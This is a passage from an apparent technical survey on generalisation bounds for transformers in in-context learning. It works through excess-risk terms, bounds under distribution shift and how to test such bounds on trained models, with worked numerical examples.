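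When m2 = 3, r2 = 1, β2 = 1, T = 10,000 and all words are about equally common, the Gaussian weights are equivalent to an equal-weight average over Tλ² positions. With λ = 0.1, this is 100 positions, and the squared bias and the variance are both of order 0.01. Halving λ reduces the squared bias to about 0.0025 but leaves only 25 effective positions, so the variance rises to about 0.04.

In general, the two parts balance at

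λ = T^(−1/(2β2 + (m2−1)r2))

and both are then of order T^(−2β2/(2β2 + (m2−1)r2)). The bandwidth is stored in the weights, so a network built for one document length has the wrong bandwidth for another.

### Theorem 1, term by term

Let L be the number of transformer blocks, H the number of attention heads per block and N the width of the network. Each feed-forward part has L_f hidden layers of width N_f. All weights lie between −B and B, and the network clips its scores to between −M and M. The theorem bounds the expected excess risk, up to constants and powers of logarithms, by the sum of four terms:

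| Term | Source | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| M(WN + HLN² + L·L_f·N_f² + L²L_f + log B)/n | choosing weights from finite data | more documents or a smaller network |
| N_f^(−4β1/(m1r1)) | approximating g | wider feed-forward networks |
| minimum over λ of λ^(2β2) + M²/(T·q(λ)^r2) | estimating h from the prompt | longer documents |
| κ_W² | uneven context embeddings | embeddings that cover the sphere more evenly |

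The minimum is over bandwidths between 1/T and 1/log(min(W, T)).

The top row comes from a covering number. Inside the brackets, WN counts the weights that store the vocabulary, HLN² counts those in attention, and L·L_f·N_f² counts those in the feed-forward networks. The other three rows make up the paper's approximation error. The proof bounds them by comparing the constructed transformer's scores with the true ones, since the divergence is at most four times the squared maximum score error.

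κ_W measures how far the average context embedding, weighted by exp[v · φ2(w)], can be from the average for a perfectly even sphere, for any vector v of length δ2. In the four-word example, unevenness would mean that the corrected average no longer pointed in the direction of h. This error does not shrink with more documents or longer ones.

An inequality in *Convergence rates of deep ReLU networks for multiclass classification* (Bos and Schmidt-Hieber, 2021) combines the approximation error and the training term in one bound. Each document counts as one classification problem with W classes, so the dependence between tokens does not affect the training term. For log ratios capped at 4M, one version bounds the excess risk by twice the approximation error plus 1,088·M·log N(F)/n and smaller terms, where N(F) is the covering number.

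### Corollary 2 and a worked case

The next step is to choose the size of the network. Wider feed-forward networks approximate g better but have more weights to learn. Setting N_f²/n equal to N_f^(−4β1/(m1r1)) gives

N_f = n^(m1r1/(2(2β1 + m1r1)))

Corollary 2 uses this width, lets the network's other dimensions grow no faster than powers of logarithms, and assumes nearly even context embeddings. Up to constants and logarithms, the excess risk is then at most

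W/n + n^(−2β1/(2β1 + m1r1)) + T^(−2β2/(2β2 + (m2−1)r2)) + W^(−2β2/(m2−1))

The four terms account for the error from learning the word embeddings, learning g, estimating h from the document, and having only a finite set of words on the sphere. The last term arises because a kernel much narrower than the gaps between words has no nearby words to average over.

The vocabulary adds only W/n because all words share the functions g and h. By comparison, the general classification rate of Bos and Schmidt-Hieber can grow almost as fast as the fourth power of the number of classes.

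Suppose there are W = 50,000 words, n = 100 million documents and T = 10,000 tokens per document. Let g have smoothness β1 = 2 and m1r1 = 4 input coordinates, and let h have smoothness β2 = 1 with m2 = 3:

| Term | r2 = 1 | r2 = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Linguistic function | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Document length | 0.01 | 0.046 |
| Spacing of words | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

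Document length, T, is the main limit on the error in both columns. With r2 = 1, doubling n would lower the sum by less than 3 per cent, while doubling T would lower it by 28 per cent. Training data would become the main limit if n fell below about 5 million documents, where W/n reaches 0.01. The linguistic term alone would not reach 0.01 until n fell to 10,000.

With r2 = 2, the threshold falls to about 1.1 million documents because the error from document length is larger. Halving that error takes documents eight times as long, compared with four times for r2 = 1.

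The figure for r2 = 2 is also too optimistic at this document length. It requires a bandwidth of 0.215, but Theorem 1 allows at most 1/log 10,000, or 0.109. With that bandwidth, fewer than two positions effectively contribute, and the document-length part of the theorem is about 0.73 instead of 0.046. The threshold for n then falls to about 70,000. The balancing bandwidth is allowed only for documents of about 1.6 million tokens or more. For r2 = 1, the required bandwidth of 0.1 is just within the limit.

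These numbers rank the terms by their rates, but they do not predict losses. Suppose that g is zero, δ2 = 1 and every direction of h is equally likely. A predictor that ignores the context then has an excess risk of 0.15 nats. An actual error of 0.01 would mean that the model had learned most of what can be learned from the context, but a hidden constant of 15 would raise a bound of 0.01 to 0.15, which is no better than ignoring the context.

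The hidden logarithms are much worse than that. In the case r1 = 2, r2 = 1, the smallest network that satisfies the theorem's conditions has two blocks, and each feed-forward part has 782 hidden layers of width 100. The network has about 23 million weights, of which 7.6 million store the vocabulary. The covering bound allows more than a million nats for each weight, largely because of the depth. At n = 100 million, log N(F)/n therefore exceeds 700,000 nats, while the corollary's two training terms add up to 0.0006. The fully written-out bound is too large to constrain the loss, and its largest part comes from training data, not document length.

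The conclusion that document length limits the error is therefore about the rates, and I would not use it to decide how to allocate a data budget. The ranking also depends on the dimensions, which are unrealistically small here. If g has more than 12 input coordinates, its term exceeds 0.01 even with 100 million documents, and with m1r1 = 30 it is 0.11. With context embeddings of 100 dimensions and r2 = 1, the document-length and word-spacing terms are both above 0.8.

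### The prompt-length term inside the approximation error

Kong and colleagues put the document-length term under approximation error, but most of it may have nothing to do with transformers. Their reference predictor knows h, whereas every transformer has to infer h from the prompt. By the risk identity for cross-entropy, this adds P(T) to the excess risk over the Bayes predictor, whatever the weights. For the best transformer in the class, that gives

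approximation error as Kong and colleagues define it = P(T) + A(F)

where A(F) compares the best transformer with the Bayes predictor. A perfect network would reduce A(F) to zero and still have an error of P(T). Anyone who adds a separate prompt-length term to Corollary 2 therefore counts it twice.

The proof bounds the error of one particular estimator, so the theorem does not show how the document-length term divides between P(T) and A(F). The term's exponent has the same form as the one in Seo and Kim's lower bound for regression, with (m2−1)r2 as the dimension. This suggests that P(T) could account for most of the term when h can be any smooth function, but Kong and colleagues do not prove a matching lower bound for their text model.

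For simpler contexts, P(T) can be much smaller. Suppose h ignores the preceding words and always returns the same vector in three dimensions. Only the vector's direction is unknown, which takes two numbers to specify. P(T) is then about 1/T, or 0.0001 at T = 10,000, a hundredth of the corollary's term. The kernel estimator averages over only 100 similar contexts in this case, when it could use all 10,000 positions. Widening the kernel would help, and a trained transformer could learn to do so.

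A transformer may need few weights to store the procedure for estimating a context, even though the estimate requires a long prompt. Ching, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers*, study independent input–label pairs, where tasks share a smoothness level but no function like g. Their transformer needs on the order of log k weights for k examples. It computes kernel weights and polynomials of the inputs, then runs about log k steps of gradient descent to fit a local polynomial. For functions of smoothness α on d-dimensional inputs, it reaches the optimal rate k^(−2α/(2α+d)) with about k^(2α/(2α+d)) training sequences, up to logarithms. By contrast, most of the weights in Kong and colleagues' network store the vocabulary and g, which are the same for every document.

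Local polynomials, unlike a Nadaraya–Watson average, can also exploit smoothness above 1. If the same method worked for text, a context function with β2 = 2 would reduce the document-length term in the example from 0.01 to 0.002. Ching and colleagues leave dependent data to future work, and Kong and colleagues leave the use of higher smoothness as an open question. One obstacle is that a local polynomial fits a smooth function, but the expected value of Y is smooth only in direction.

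### Bounded scores

Kong and colleagues say they do not intend their model to generate text. In real text, a few words often have nearly all the probability, but the model's bounded scores give every word some probability. With m1 = 2, δ1 = δ2 = 1 and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the scores lie between −3 and 3. No word can then have a probability above e⁶/50,000, or 0.8 per cent, not even "was" after "Yesterday, the weather". To allow a probability of 90 per cent, the scores would have to range from at least −6.5 to 6.5.

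Some limit on confidence is necessary, because log loss is infinite if a model gives zero probability to a token that then occurs. Bos and Schmidt-Hieber prove that the expected loss after training can therefore be infinite even with quite small classes of predictors. They cap the log ratio in the risk instead of bounding the true probabilities, so a bound for more concentrated distributions seems possible, at least for the training part.

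The kernel part relies more heavily on bounded scores. Bounded scores guarantee that each document's Markov chain gradually loses its dependence on its starting point and visits all contexts with similar frequency, but this guarantee weakens exponentially as the scores grow. With scores up to 3 and r1 = 2, the proof's bound on mixing becomes useful only after about 200 million tokens. The actual chain probably mixes far faster, but the theorem hides this constant by requiring a "sufficiently large" T, and a document of 10,000 tokens may be too short.

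### Nearly even embeddings

The assumption about context embeddings holds with high probability if the word embeddings are random points on a sphere in three or more dimensions. There is no reason to expect trained embeddings to be distributed this way, since related words form clusters and some words have few neighbours.

The definition of q(λ) makes the bound sensitive to the most isolated word. If a single word has no neighbour within λ, then q(λ) = 1/W, and for r2 = 1 the variance term is at least W/T, which is 5 in the example and no better than counting. But the average error might hardly change, since a rare, isolated word affects few predictions. A bound that averaged over words would be more informative.

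Unevenness over the whole sphere, measured by κ_W, adds a term to the bound that more data will not remove. With m2 = 3 and δ2 = 1, Theorem 1 allows κ_W up to 0.125, and a value of 0.1 adds 0.01, as much as the document-length term. This may be a weakness of the construction. The embeddings are the same in every document, so the distortion is fixed, and a feed-forward network could perhaps learn to correct for it.

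### Exact minimisation

The theorem assumes an empirical risk minimiser and, for simplicity, omits the term for imperfect training. In the inequality of Bos and Schmidt-Hieber, that term is the optimisation error (the trained network's average training loss minus the minimum) multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2. In the worked case, an optimisation error of 0.01 nats would about double the leading term. Ching and colleagues show that, in their regression setting, any network whose training loss is close enough to the minimum keeps the optimal rate.

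This covers imperfect training only in a formal sense, because no one knows the minimum for a large network. The theory also gives no reason to expect gradient descent to find the kernel estimator. A regression experiment by Ching and colleagues is somewhat encouraging. They trained a 12-block transformer on random functions of three variables and tested it on prompts with 15 to 35 examples. Its error fell with prompt length much as a local cubic estimator's did, and was lower at every length tested. The experiment shows that a transformer can predict competitively on independent examples, but not that it learned the same algorithm or would do so on text.

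### Whether document length could speed up learning of g

Longer documents reduce the error in h but not in g, although g affects every token. This is because the training loss scores only one prediction per document. If each of a document's T predictions counted as much as a separate document, the embedding term in the example would fall from W/n = 0.0005 to W/(nT) = 0.00000005.

Real training scores every position, so a faster rate for g is plausible, but a proof would have to deal with the dependence between predictions in the same document. Kong and colleagues leave the question open and consider it less relevant because n is much larger than T in applications.

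In the worked case, their judgement is right as far as the rates go, because removing both training terms would lower the sum by only about 6 per cent. It is less convincing for a small collection of long documents. With one million documents of 10,000 tokens, W/n is 0.05, five times the document-length term, and a rate in nT would remove almost all of that 0.05. The judgement is also less convincing when g is more complicated. With m1r1 = 30 and n = 100 million, replacing n with nT would reduce the linguistic term from 0.11 to 0.04, which is still above the document-length term of 0.01.

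## Checking for distribution shift

Almost every bound so far assumes that test prompts come from the same distribution as the training sequences. Language model users have no reason to write prompts that satisfy this assumption, so it helps to know where a proof relies on it and how much of the bound still holds when it fails.

### Where a proof uses the assumption

Let M be the trained model and M* the best predictor in the class. Write R̂ for the average loss on the training sequences and R for the expected loss on new sequences from the training distribution. Then

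R(M) − R(M*) = [R(M) − R̂(M)] + [R̂(M) − R̂(M*)] + [R̂(M*) − R(M*)]

The middle bracket is at most zero because M minimises the training loss. The outer brackets shrink as n grows, because R̂ averages n independent draws whose mean is R. If the test prompts come from another distribution, with expected loss R′, the excess risk has two more terms:

[R′(M) − R(M)] + [R(M*) − R′(M*)]

Each of these compares one predictor's loss on two distributions, and increasing n does not necessarily make them small. Wakayama and Suzuki remove them by assuming that test tasks come from the same mixture as training tasks, and test inputs from the same distribution as training inputs.

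Take a model that learned to translate from examples in its prompt. Four kinds of change can break the assumption:

- The inputs change, for example from everyday words to medical terms.
- The task frequencies change. Welsh was rare in training, but most users want Welsh.
- The task lies outside the training support, meaning that it had no chance of appearing in training. The target language might be one that a user has just invented.
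- The prompt has a different format or length, such as 500 word pairs instead of five.

### A rare coin and a missing coin

Suppose 99 per cent of the training coins have bias 0.2 and 1 per cent have bias 0.8, but every test coin has bias 0.8. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. The Bayes predictor typically takes five or six tosses to overcome its initial odds of 99 to 1 against 0.8.

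The regret bound limits the Bayes predictor's total excess log loss to log(1/π), where π is the true coin's prior probability. For π = 0.01, the limit is 6.6 bits, and the total approaches it as the posterior concentrates on the true coin. A rare task therefore adds a fixed total excess loss, and the average per toss over k tosses falls as 1/k.

Shift does more harm when the test task is missing from the training distribution. Suppose the training coins have bias 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance and the test coin has bias 0.6. Before any toss, the Bayes predictor outputs 1/2, and its excess loss is 0.029 bits. As the prompt grows, the tosses favour 0.8 over 0.2, so the prediction moves towards 0.8 and the excess loss settles at 0.151 bits per toss, about five times its value with no prompt.

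A trained network might not even follow the Bayes predictor here. Only about one training sequence in a million would have exactly 60 heads in 100 tosses, so the training loss hardly constrains what the network does with such a prompt.

### When only the inputs change

In regression, a change of inputs leaves the Bayes predictor itself intact. The posterior depends on the examples in the prompt, and the distribution that produced their inputs cancels out. Only the network's imitation of the Bayes predictor can get worse, and Theorem 3.4 of Wakayama and Suzuki limits by how much:

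|Bayes gap on test inputs − Bayes gap on training inputs| ≤ 2(B_M + B_f)(L + Λ) · W

Here B_M limits the size of the model's outputs and B_f the size of the true function values. L measures how sharply the Bayes predictor can respond to a change in the prompt, and Λ is the same measure for the network. W is the Wasserstein distance between training and test prompts, averaged over prompt lengths from 1 to T. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that training prompts would have to move to match the distribution of test prompts. The distance between two prompts is the average distance between their matching examples plus the distance between their new inputs, with each distance raised to the power α from the smoothness condition.

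To prove the theorem, let D be the difference between the model's prediction and the Bayes prediction, so that the Bayes gap is the average of D². Pair each training prompt with a nearby test prompt, and let D′ be the difference there. Then D² − D′² = (D + D′)(D − D′). The factor D + D′ is at most 2(B_M + B_f), and D − D′ is at most L + Λ times the distance between the two prompts. Averaging over the best pairing gives the result.

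The constants determine whether the result is useful. If B_M, B_f and L + Λ are all 1, an average movement of 0.01 adds at most 0.04 to the Bayes gap. But Wakayama and Suzuki let the network's sensitivity grow roughly as m^(1/2+1/d), where m is the number of features and d is the dimension of an example. For m = 1,000 and d = 6 this is 100, and the same movement could then add 4, the largest gap possible. Extra features therefore reduce the approximation error but weaken the guarantee under shift. Wakayama and Suzuki suggest limiting the sensitivity with spectral normalisation, which caps the size of the weight matrices.

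The posterior variance also changes, but only as much as the new inputs make the problem harder or easier. Suppose the task is a slope with prior variance 1, and the label noise has variance 1. After ten examples with inputs of size 1, the posterior variance of the next prediction is 0.091. Doubling all the inputs, including the new one, raises it to 0.098.

### Tasks that were rare in training

In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan extend the rare-coin calculation to tasks that vary continuously. Let π be the density of the training tasks, and let the prompt contain k tokens from a task θ*. Their Theorem 2 gives

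average divergence from θ* ≤ [(1+a)/(1−a)] · log(1/π(θ*)) / k + terms of order (log k)/k

The left side is a Rényi divergence per token, averaged over prompts and over tasks drawn from the posterior. Like the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it is zero when two tasks produce the same sequences. Its order, a, can be any number between 0 and 1, and the factor in front is 3 when a = 1/2. The theorem holds for any dependence between tokens, provided that π(θ*) is positive and mild conditions on tails and smoothness are met. It applies to the Bayes predictor, not to a trained network.

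Because π is a density, changing the units used to measure tasks adds a constant to log(1/π), so its value is meaningful only when we compare tasks or priors. For a fixed task, the (log k)/k terms eventually dominate as k grows, so the training density matters most for tasks with π(θ*) well below 1/k.

How fast log(1/π) grows depends on the tails of the training distribution. A Gaussian density falls as e^(−θ²/2), so log(1/π) grows as θ²/2. The density of a Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom falls only as |θ|^(−(ν+1)), so log(1/π) grows as (ν+1) log|θ|. The table compares a Gaussian with a Student-t with ν = 3, both scaled to variance 1:

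| True task θ* | log(1/π), Gaussian | log(1/π), Student-t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 9.7 |

The Gaussian prior is better for moderately unusual tasks, but the Student-t prior is much better for tasks beyond about 2.8 standard deviations. Suppose a prompt contains 20 measurements of θ* = 5, each with noise of variance 1. The Gaussian prior pulls the posterior mean towards zero by 0.24 on average, while the Student-t prior pulls it by only about 0.04.

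The bound ranks the priors correctly here, but it is much larger than the error. With the Gaussian prior and a = 1/2, the left side of the theorem is 0.037 and the leading term on the right is 2.0. The squared pull in this example falls as 1/k², faster than the theorem's 1/k.

A sharper version of the theorem shows that if π(θ*) is zero, the error no longer vanishes as k grows, as with the missing coin.

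### Experiments with heavy tails

Azizian and Hasan trained GPT-2-style transformers on linear regression with eight coefficients and 64 examples per prompt. The coefficients came from a Gaussian or from Student-t distributions with 3, 5 or 10 degrees of freedom, all with the same variance, and every training step used new tasks. At test time, they moved the mean of the coefficients away from zero. Models trained with lighter-tailed distributions did best for small shifts, and those trained with heavier-tailed ones did best for large shifts.

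They repeated the test with Ornstein–Uhlenbeck processes, random paths that keep drifting back towards a mean level. The mean level and the speed of return vary between tasks, and the model predicts the next point from up to 32 earlier ones. Heavy tails again helped at large shifts, this time with little loss of accuracy on unshifted tasks.

Heavy-tailed distributions also require more training tasks, as Azizian and Hasan's Theorem 1 on the generalisation gap predicts. When they trained on a small, fixed set of regression tasks, the heavy-tailed distributions lost their advantage on shifted tasks. A heavy-tailed mixture is therefore a good choice only if K is large and large shifts are likely. Reweighting existing tasks to imitate a uniform distribution is a weak substitute, as it gave small improvements at large shifts for the Student-t distributions and almost none for another family.

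I find the trend in these experiments more convincing than the explanation. For Gaussian coefficients, the Bayes predictor is ridge regression. After 64 examples, a shift of 5 in every coefficient adds only about 0.005 to its squared error, compared with about 0.04 from label noise. Azizian and Hasan's ridge baseline also stayed constant across shifts, so most of the transformers' extra error was probably a Bayes gap on prompts that were rare in training, which Theorem 2 does not cover.

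Another of their results supports the same conclusion. A wider Gaussian has a higher density at distant tasks, so according to the theorem it should help there. But in the experiment, changing the variance affected only the accuracy on unshifted tasks. Azizian and Hasan acknowledge that their evidence for the mechanism is indirect.

### Shifts with a limited χ² divergence

A guarantee for a trained network has to include its Bayes gap. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, do this with the χ² divergence between test frequencies μ and training frequencies π, where

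χ² + 1 = Σ μ(θ)² / π(θ)

This sum is 1 if the frequencies match and infinite if a test task never occurs in training. For the rare coin it is 1/0.01, or 100. Their bound is

expected squared error on test tasks ≤ 4R √[(χ² + 1) · G] + 2V

where all predictions and true values lie between −R and R, G is the Bayes gap on the training distribution, and V is the Bayes predictor's own squared error on the test tasks.

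The derivation starts from the fact that the model's squared error is at most twice its squared distance from the Bayes predictor plus twice the Bayes predictor's squared error. Weighting each training task by μ/π turns a training average of the squared distance into a test average. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then separates the weights from the squared distance, which produces the square root.

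The square root makes the bound much looser. With R = 1 and G = 0.0001, the network's part of the bound is 0.04 without any shift and 0.4 for the rare coin. If no task is more than 100 times as common at test time as in training, we can skip Cauchy–Schwarz and multiply G by 100, which makes the network's part at most 0.02. The χ² version is useful when a few tasks have very large ratios but the average ratio is moderate.

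Only the network's part depends on the χ² divergence, and better training can shrink that part. Ma and colleagues analyse V for training mixtures of functions with several levels of smoothness. They prove that the Bayes predictor reaches the rate k^(−2β/(2β+d)) on every function of smoothness β, where d is the dimension of the inputs. A large enough transformer with enough training sequences therefore reaches this rate for every test distribution within a fixed χ² divergence of the training tasks of smoothness β. If the ratio of test to training frequencies is bounded above, even a method that knows the test distribution cannot improve on this rate.

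The constant in front of the rate does not depend on how large a shift the theorem allows, but the required network size and n do, and the theorem gives no formula for either. In simulations with 30 examples and five input variables, the errors on shifted and unshifted tasks were close.

A seemingly modest shift can have an enormous χ² divergence. If the training tasks are Gaussian and the test tasks have the same variance but a mean five standard deviations away, χ² + 1 is e^25, or 72 billion. If the training tasks instead have the Student-t distribution from the table, χ² + 1 is about 330. This comparison is a better argument for heavy tails than Theorem 2 because it applies to the trained network.

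Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?*, apply the χ² condition to prompts that are data sets. From each data set, the transformer estimates a quantity such as the average effect of a medical treatment, together with a confidence region. If J numbers describe a population, and J grows slowly with the size of the data set, then about J² training data sets, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for the estimates to be as precise as statistical theory allows in large samples. The guarantee holds for nearly all test populations when the χ² divergence is bounded.

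A classical statistical guarantee is stronger because it must hold for one fixed population. If the training distribution is continuous, a single population has infinite χ² divergence from it. Yan and colleagues still prove a guarantee, but it needs exp(C J² log k) training data sets, where C is a constant and k is the size of the test data set. With J = 5, k = 1,000 and C = 1, that is about 10^75 data sets instead of 25. They also show that an exponential number is unavoidable if the guarantee must cover every network with a nearly minimal training loss.

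A particular network can have a much lower error than such a guarantee allows. For example, one transformer had a mean absolute error of 0.055 on a benchmark built from a trial with premature infants, though its training simulator did not generate the benchmark's data. The best of the eight other methods had an error of 0.069.

An infinite χ² divergence between tasks can also be a false alarm, because the network responds to prompts and similar tasks produce similar prompts. For example, the divergence between a fair coin and coins with uniformly distributed biases is infinite, but between the distributions of 100 tosses, χ² + 1 is only 5.7. For the missing coin with bias 0.6, the same calculation gives more than ten million.

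### Task alignment in linear attention

*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) replaces the bound with an exact formula for one simple model. The model is a single attention layer without softmax, trained on linear regression with d coefficients. The coefficients have covariance matrix C_train in training and C_test at test time. The input distribution stays the same, and the labels have noise of variance ρ.

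The formula holds in the limit where T, k and K grow in proportion to d, and n in proportion to d². For n > d² it is

error = ρ + (ρ + c_test)(d/k) · v + ⟨C_test, 𝒦⟩

where c_train and c_test are the average eigenvalues of the two covariance matrices, ⟨A, B⟩ is the trace of AB divided by d, and

- σ = (ρ + c_train) d/T
- F(z) = {[1 − d/K + (d/K) z t(z)] C_train + zI}^(−1), with t(z) the trace of F(z) divided by d
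- q = [ρ + σ − σ² t(σ)] / (n/d² − 1)
- v = 1 + (q − 2σ) t(σ) − σ² t′(σ)
- 𝒦 = q F(σ) − σ² F′(σ)

With fewer than d² sequences, a further correction enters σ, q, v and 𝒦.

The alignment measure is ⟨C_test, 𝒦⟩, and larger values mean worse alignment. It is easiest to interpret with unlimited tasks and training sequences. If coefficient i varies independently of the others, with variance c_i in training and c′_i at test time, the error becomes

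ρ + average over i of [ (σ/(c_i+σ))² c′_i + (ρ + c_test)(d/k)(c_i/(c_i+σ))² ]

The trained layer multiplies its raw estimate of coefficient i by c_i/(c_i+σ). If a coefficient hardly varied in training, this factor is close to zero, so the layer's predictions leave out most of that coefficient's effect in a test task. If c_i is zero, this part of the error equals c′_i, and a longer prompt does not reduce it.

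Suppose half the coefficients have training variance 1.5 and the other half 0.5, labels have no noise, and T = k = 2d. Then σ = 0.5, and the results are as follows:

| Test variances | Alignment measure | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 0.5, as in training | 0.109 | 0.313 |
| 2 and 0 | 0.063 | 0.266 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.250 | 0.453 |

A distribution shift can reduce the error. Letey and colleagues prove that, for n > d² and a fixed total test variance, the error is lowest when all the test variation lies in the direction that varied most in training.

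They also found that more training tasks can increase the error when alignment is poor. A layer trained on few tasks predicts values close to zero. After training on many tasks, it makes full use of the coefficients that varied in training, which adds noise if the test tasks vary in other ways.

When K is small, training on a distribution concentrated on fewer directions than the test distribution can give a lower error than training on the test distribution. This advantage shrinks as K grows. With unlimited tasks and sequences and T = k, matching the test distribution is best for this layer, because training then minimises the test error.

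Letey and colleagues tested whether their measure applies beyond linear attention by training a two-layer transformer with softmax attention on the same kind of regression task, with d = 20. Across test distributions, the rank correlation between their measure and the transformer's error was 0.99. For a simpler measure, the trace of C_test times the inverse of C_train, the correlation was 0.96. This simpler measure needs only the two covariance matrices, so it is a reasonable first check.

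### Prompts of a different length or format

Wakayama and Suzuki bound only the average Bayes gap over prompt lengths, so the gap at any one length k ≤ T can be up to T times the average. With T = 100, an average gap of 0.0001 guarantees only that the gap at a given length is at most 0.01. Their theorem gives no guarantee for prompts longer than T.

A linear attention layer trained on short prompts can have a higher error on long prompts than a layer trained on long ones. In the example with matching variances, increasing k from 2d to 20d lowers its error from 0.313 to 0.130, but a layer trained at T = 20d would reach 0.047. The layer trained on short prompts keeps shrinking its estimates by the amount that suits short prompts, so its error never falls below 0.109.

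The theorems of Xie et al. and Wies et al. cover unfamiliar formats, with a fixed penalty for each example. They don't apply to formats that had probability zero in training, because the posterior is undefined for them.

### A checklist for shift

Nobody can list the tasks in a web-scale training set, so most of these measurements will be estimates. One indirect method is to train a classifier to distinguish test prompts from training text. If it does little better than chance, the shift is probably small. Its output probabilities can also be used to estimate the density ratio. More than one row of the table can apply to the same prompt.

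| What changes | What to measure | What survives, with its penalty | Where there is no guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Wasserstein distance between prompts; sensitivity of the network | Wakayama and Suzuki: training Bayes gap plus smoothness constants times distance | χ² bounds, if test inputs fall where training had none |
| Task frequencies | largest frequency ratio, or χ² | Ma and colleagues: Bayes gap enters as √[(χ²+1)G]. For the Bayes predictor only, Azizian and Hasan: log(1/π)/k | average-risk bounds without a limit on the ratio or on χ² |
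| Task outside the support | whether the loss falls along the prompt; how much the training tasks varied in the new direction | Letey and colleagues: exact error, for linear attention only | χ² bounds between tasks; convergence to the true task as k grows |
| Length | loss at each prompt length separately | for k ≤ T, up to T times the average Bayes gap | k > T, except for linear attention |
| Format | evidence per example against the penalty for the format | Xie et al. and Wies et al.: fixed penalty per example | formats with probability zero in training |

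## Testing the bounds on trained models

Experiments can show which parts of a worst-case bound apply to real networks, but only if they measure the quantity the theorem bounds.

### Designing a test

The best test uses a process for which we can compute the Bayes predictor exactly, such as coin tosses, random Markov chains or linear regression with Gaussian coefficients. We then measure the Bayes gap by averaging the squared difference, or the divergence, between the model's prediction and the Bayes prediction across prompts.

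Subtracting one measured loss from another gives the same number with much more noise. If the true gap is D nats per token, the difference between the two losses on a single token has a standard deviation of about √(2D). Measuring a gap of 0.00001 nats, close to that of Feder and Urbanke's coin model, to within 10 per cent would take about 20 million tokens. Averaging divergences avoids this noise because the divergence at a prompt does not depend on which token comes next.

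The experiment should vary one sample size at a time and keep the rest fixed, including the number of training steps. Otherwise a model with more data may do better only because it trained for longer.

A gap that shrinks with more data is weak evidence for a particular bound, because almost any theory predicts that more data will help. Azizian and Hasan's Volterra and heavy-tail experiments, which checked what kinds of data need more tasks, are somewhat stronger tests of this kind. A matching exponent is much more specific evidence, and it requires the slope of the logarithm of the gap against the logarithm of the sample size to equal the predicted power. A matching constant would be even stronger evidence, but many of these theorems don't specify their constants.

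### A joint fit in sequences and length

Wakayama and Suzuki come close to this design. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer on prompts drawn equally often from two families of functions of five variables, both with exact Bayes predictors. In one set of runs, they varied the number of training prompts n from 128 to 8,192, with prompt lengths T of 5, 10 and 15. In the other, they varied T from 1 to 14, with n at 500, 1,000 and 2,000. Every run had 10,000 steps with 64 prompts per step, so each prompt appeared about 5,000 times when n was 128 but only about 78 times when n was 8,192.

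They pooled the measured Bayes gaps and fitted three curves:

| Curve | R² |
|---|---|
| a + b(nT)^(−β) + c/n | 0.912 |
| a + b·n^(−β) | 0.030 |
| a + c·T^(−γ) | 0.016 |

The gap clearly depends on both n and T, so the two single-variable curves are weak baselines. A curve in n alone gives the same value for all eight lengths at n = 1,000. A curve with separate exponents for n and T would be a better comparison, because it would test whether the gap depends on them through their product.

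The fit also does not establish the exponent. For examples of dimension 6 and a Bayes predictor with smoothness 1, the theorem gives β = 1/4 if the number of features grows with the data, and β = 1 with a constant added to the bound if it stays fixed. The transformer had the same size in every run, so it is unclear which value to expect. The R² cannot identify the right value because β is a free parameter, and even a wrong exponent can fit well. If the true gap were exactly (nT)^(−1/4) at eight sizes doubling from 640 to 81,920, a curve with exponent 1/2 and a free constant would have an R² of 0.98, and one with exponent 1 would still reach 0.85.

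The 1/n term is even harder to detect. With n = 128 and T = 15, and ignoring constants, the theorem's (nT)^(−1/4) term is 0.15 and its 1/n term is 0.008. Longer sequences from fewer tasks would better test whether the number of tasks limits the error.

The test prompts also grew along with the training prompts, so part of the improvement with T could come from testing at lengths where the Bayes predictor is easier to imitate. Training at several lengths and testing at a common one would separate this effect from that of longer training prompts. The theorem assumes uniform attention and exact minimisation of the training loss, while these transformers used softmax attention and a fixed number of training steps. It is encouraging that the trend holds despite both differences, but they mean that the experiment supports the general trend more than the proof.

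### Sweeps on GINC

For text-like data, *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* has the widest set of sweeps. On GINC, accuracy rose with every sample size and with prompt length, as the theorem predicts. But every run trained the four-layer model for 20 epochs, so five times as many sequences also means five times as many training steps. The results therefore mix the benefit of more data with that of longer training.

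The same grid of runs could test the bound more sharply. For known topics, the bound falls as 1/√(KsT), so the number of sequences and their length should be interchangeable. With ten topics, using 20 sequences of 10,240 tokens per topic, 40 of 5,120 or 80 of 2,560 always gives 204,800 tokens per topic, so the error should be about the same if the rate is right. It would also help to measure the divergence from the exact Bayes predictor, because the theorem concerns predicted probabilities and accuracy counts only the top answer. A standard algorithm can compute this predictor for a mixture of hidden Markov models.

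Larger vocabularies raised accuracy, even though complexity terms usually grow with vocabulary size W. More diverse data is the reason Gong and colleagues give. Another possible explanation is that GINC assigns tokens to hidden states at random. With 50 tokens, about 83 per cent of the states share their token with another state, compared with about 45 per cent with 150 tokens, so a larger vocabulary makes the hidden state easier to recognise.

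As in Xie and colleagues' experiments, in-context learning failed when the training data contained random transitions, even though the model had seen every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. The Bayesian account predicts this failure, because if the training sequences have no persistent hidden rule, the Bayes predictor for them does not infer one from the prompt. This experiment tests the assumption that training and test tasks match, but not the size of the bound.

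Gong and colleagues also trained transformers on linear dynamical systems with between 1,024 and 131,072 topics. The error fell as the number of topics grew, sometimes in sudden drops that a smooth 1/√K rate would not produce, possibly because the models switched from memorising the training tasks to using a rule that works for new ones.

### From memorising tasks to generalising

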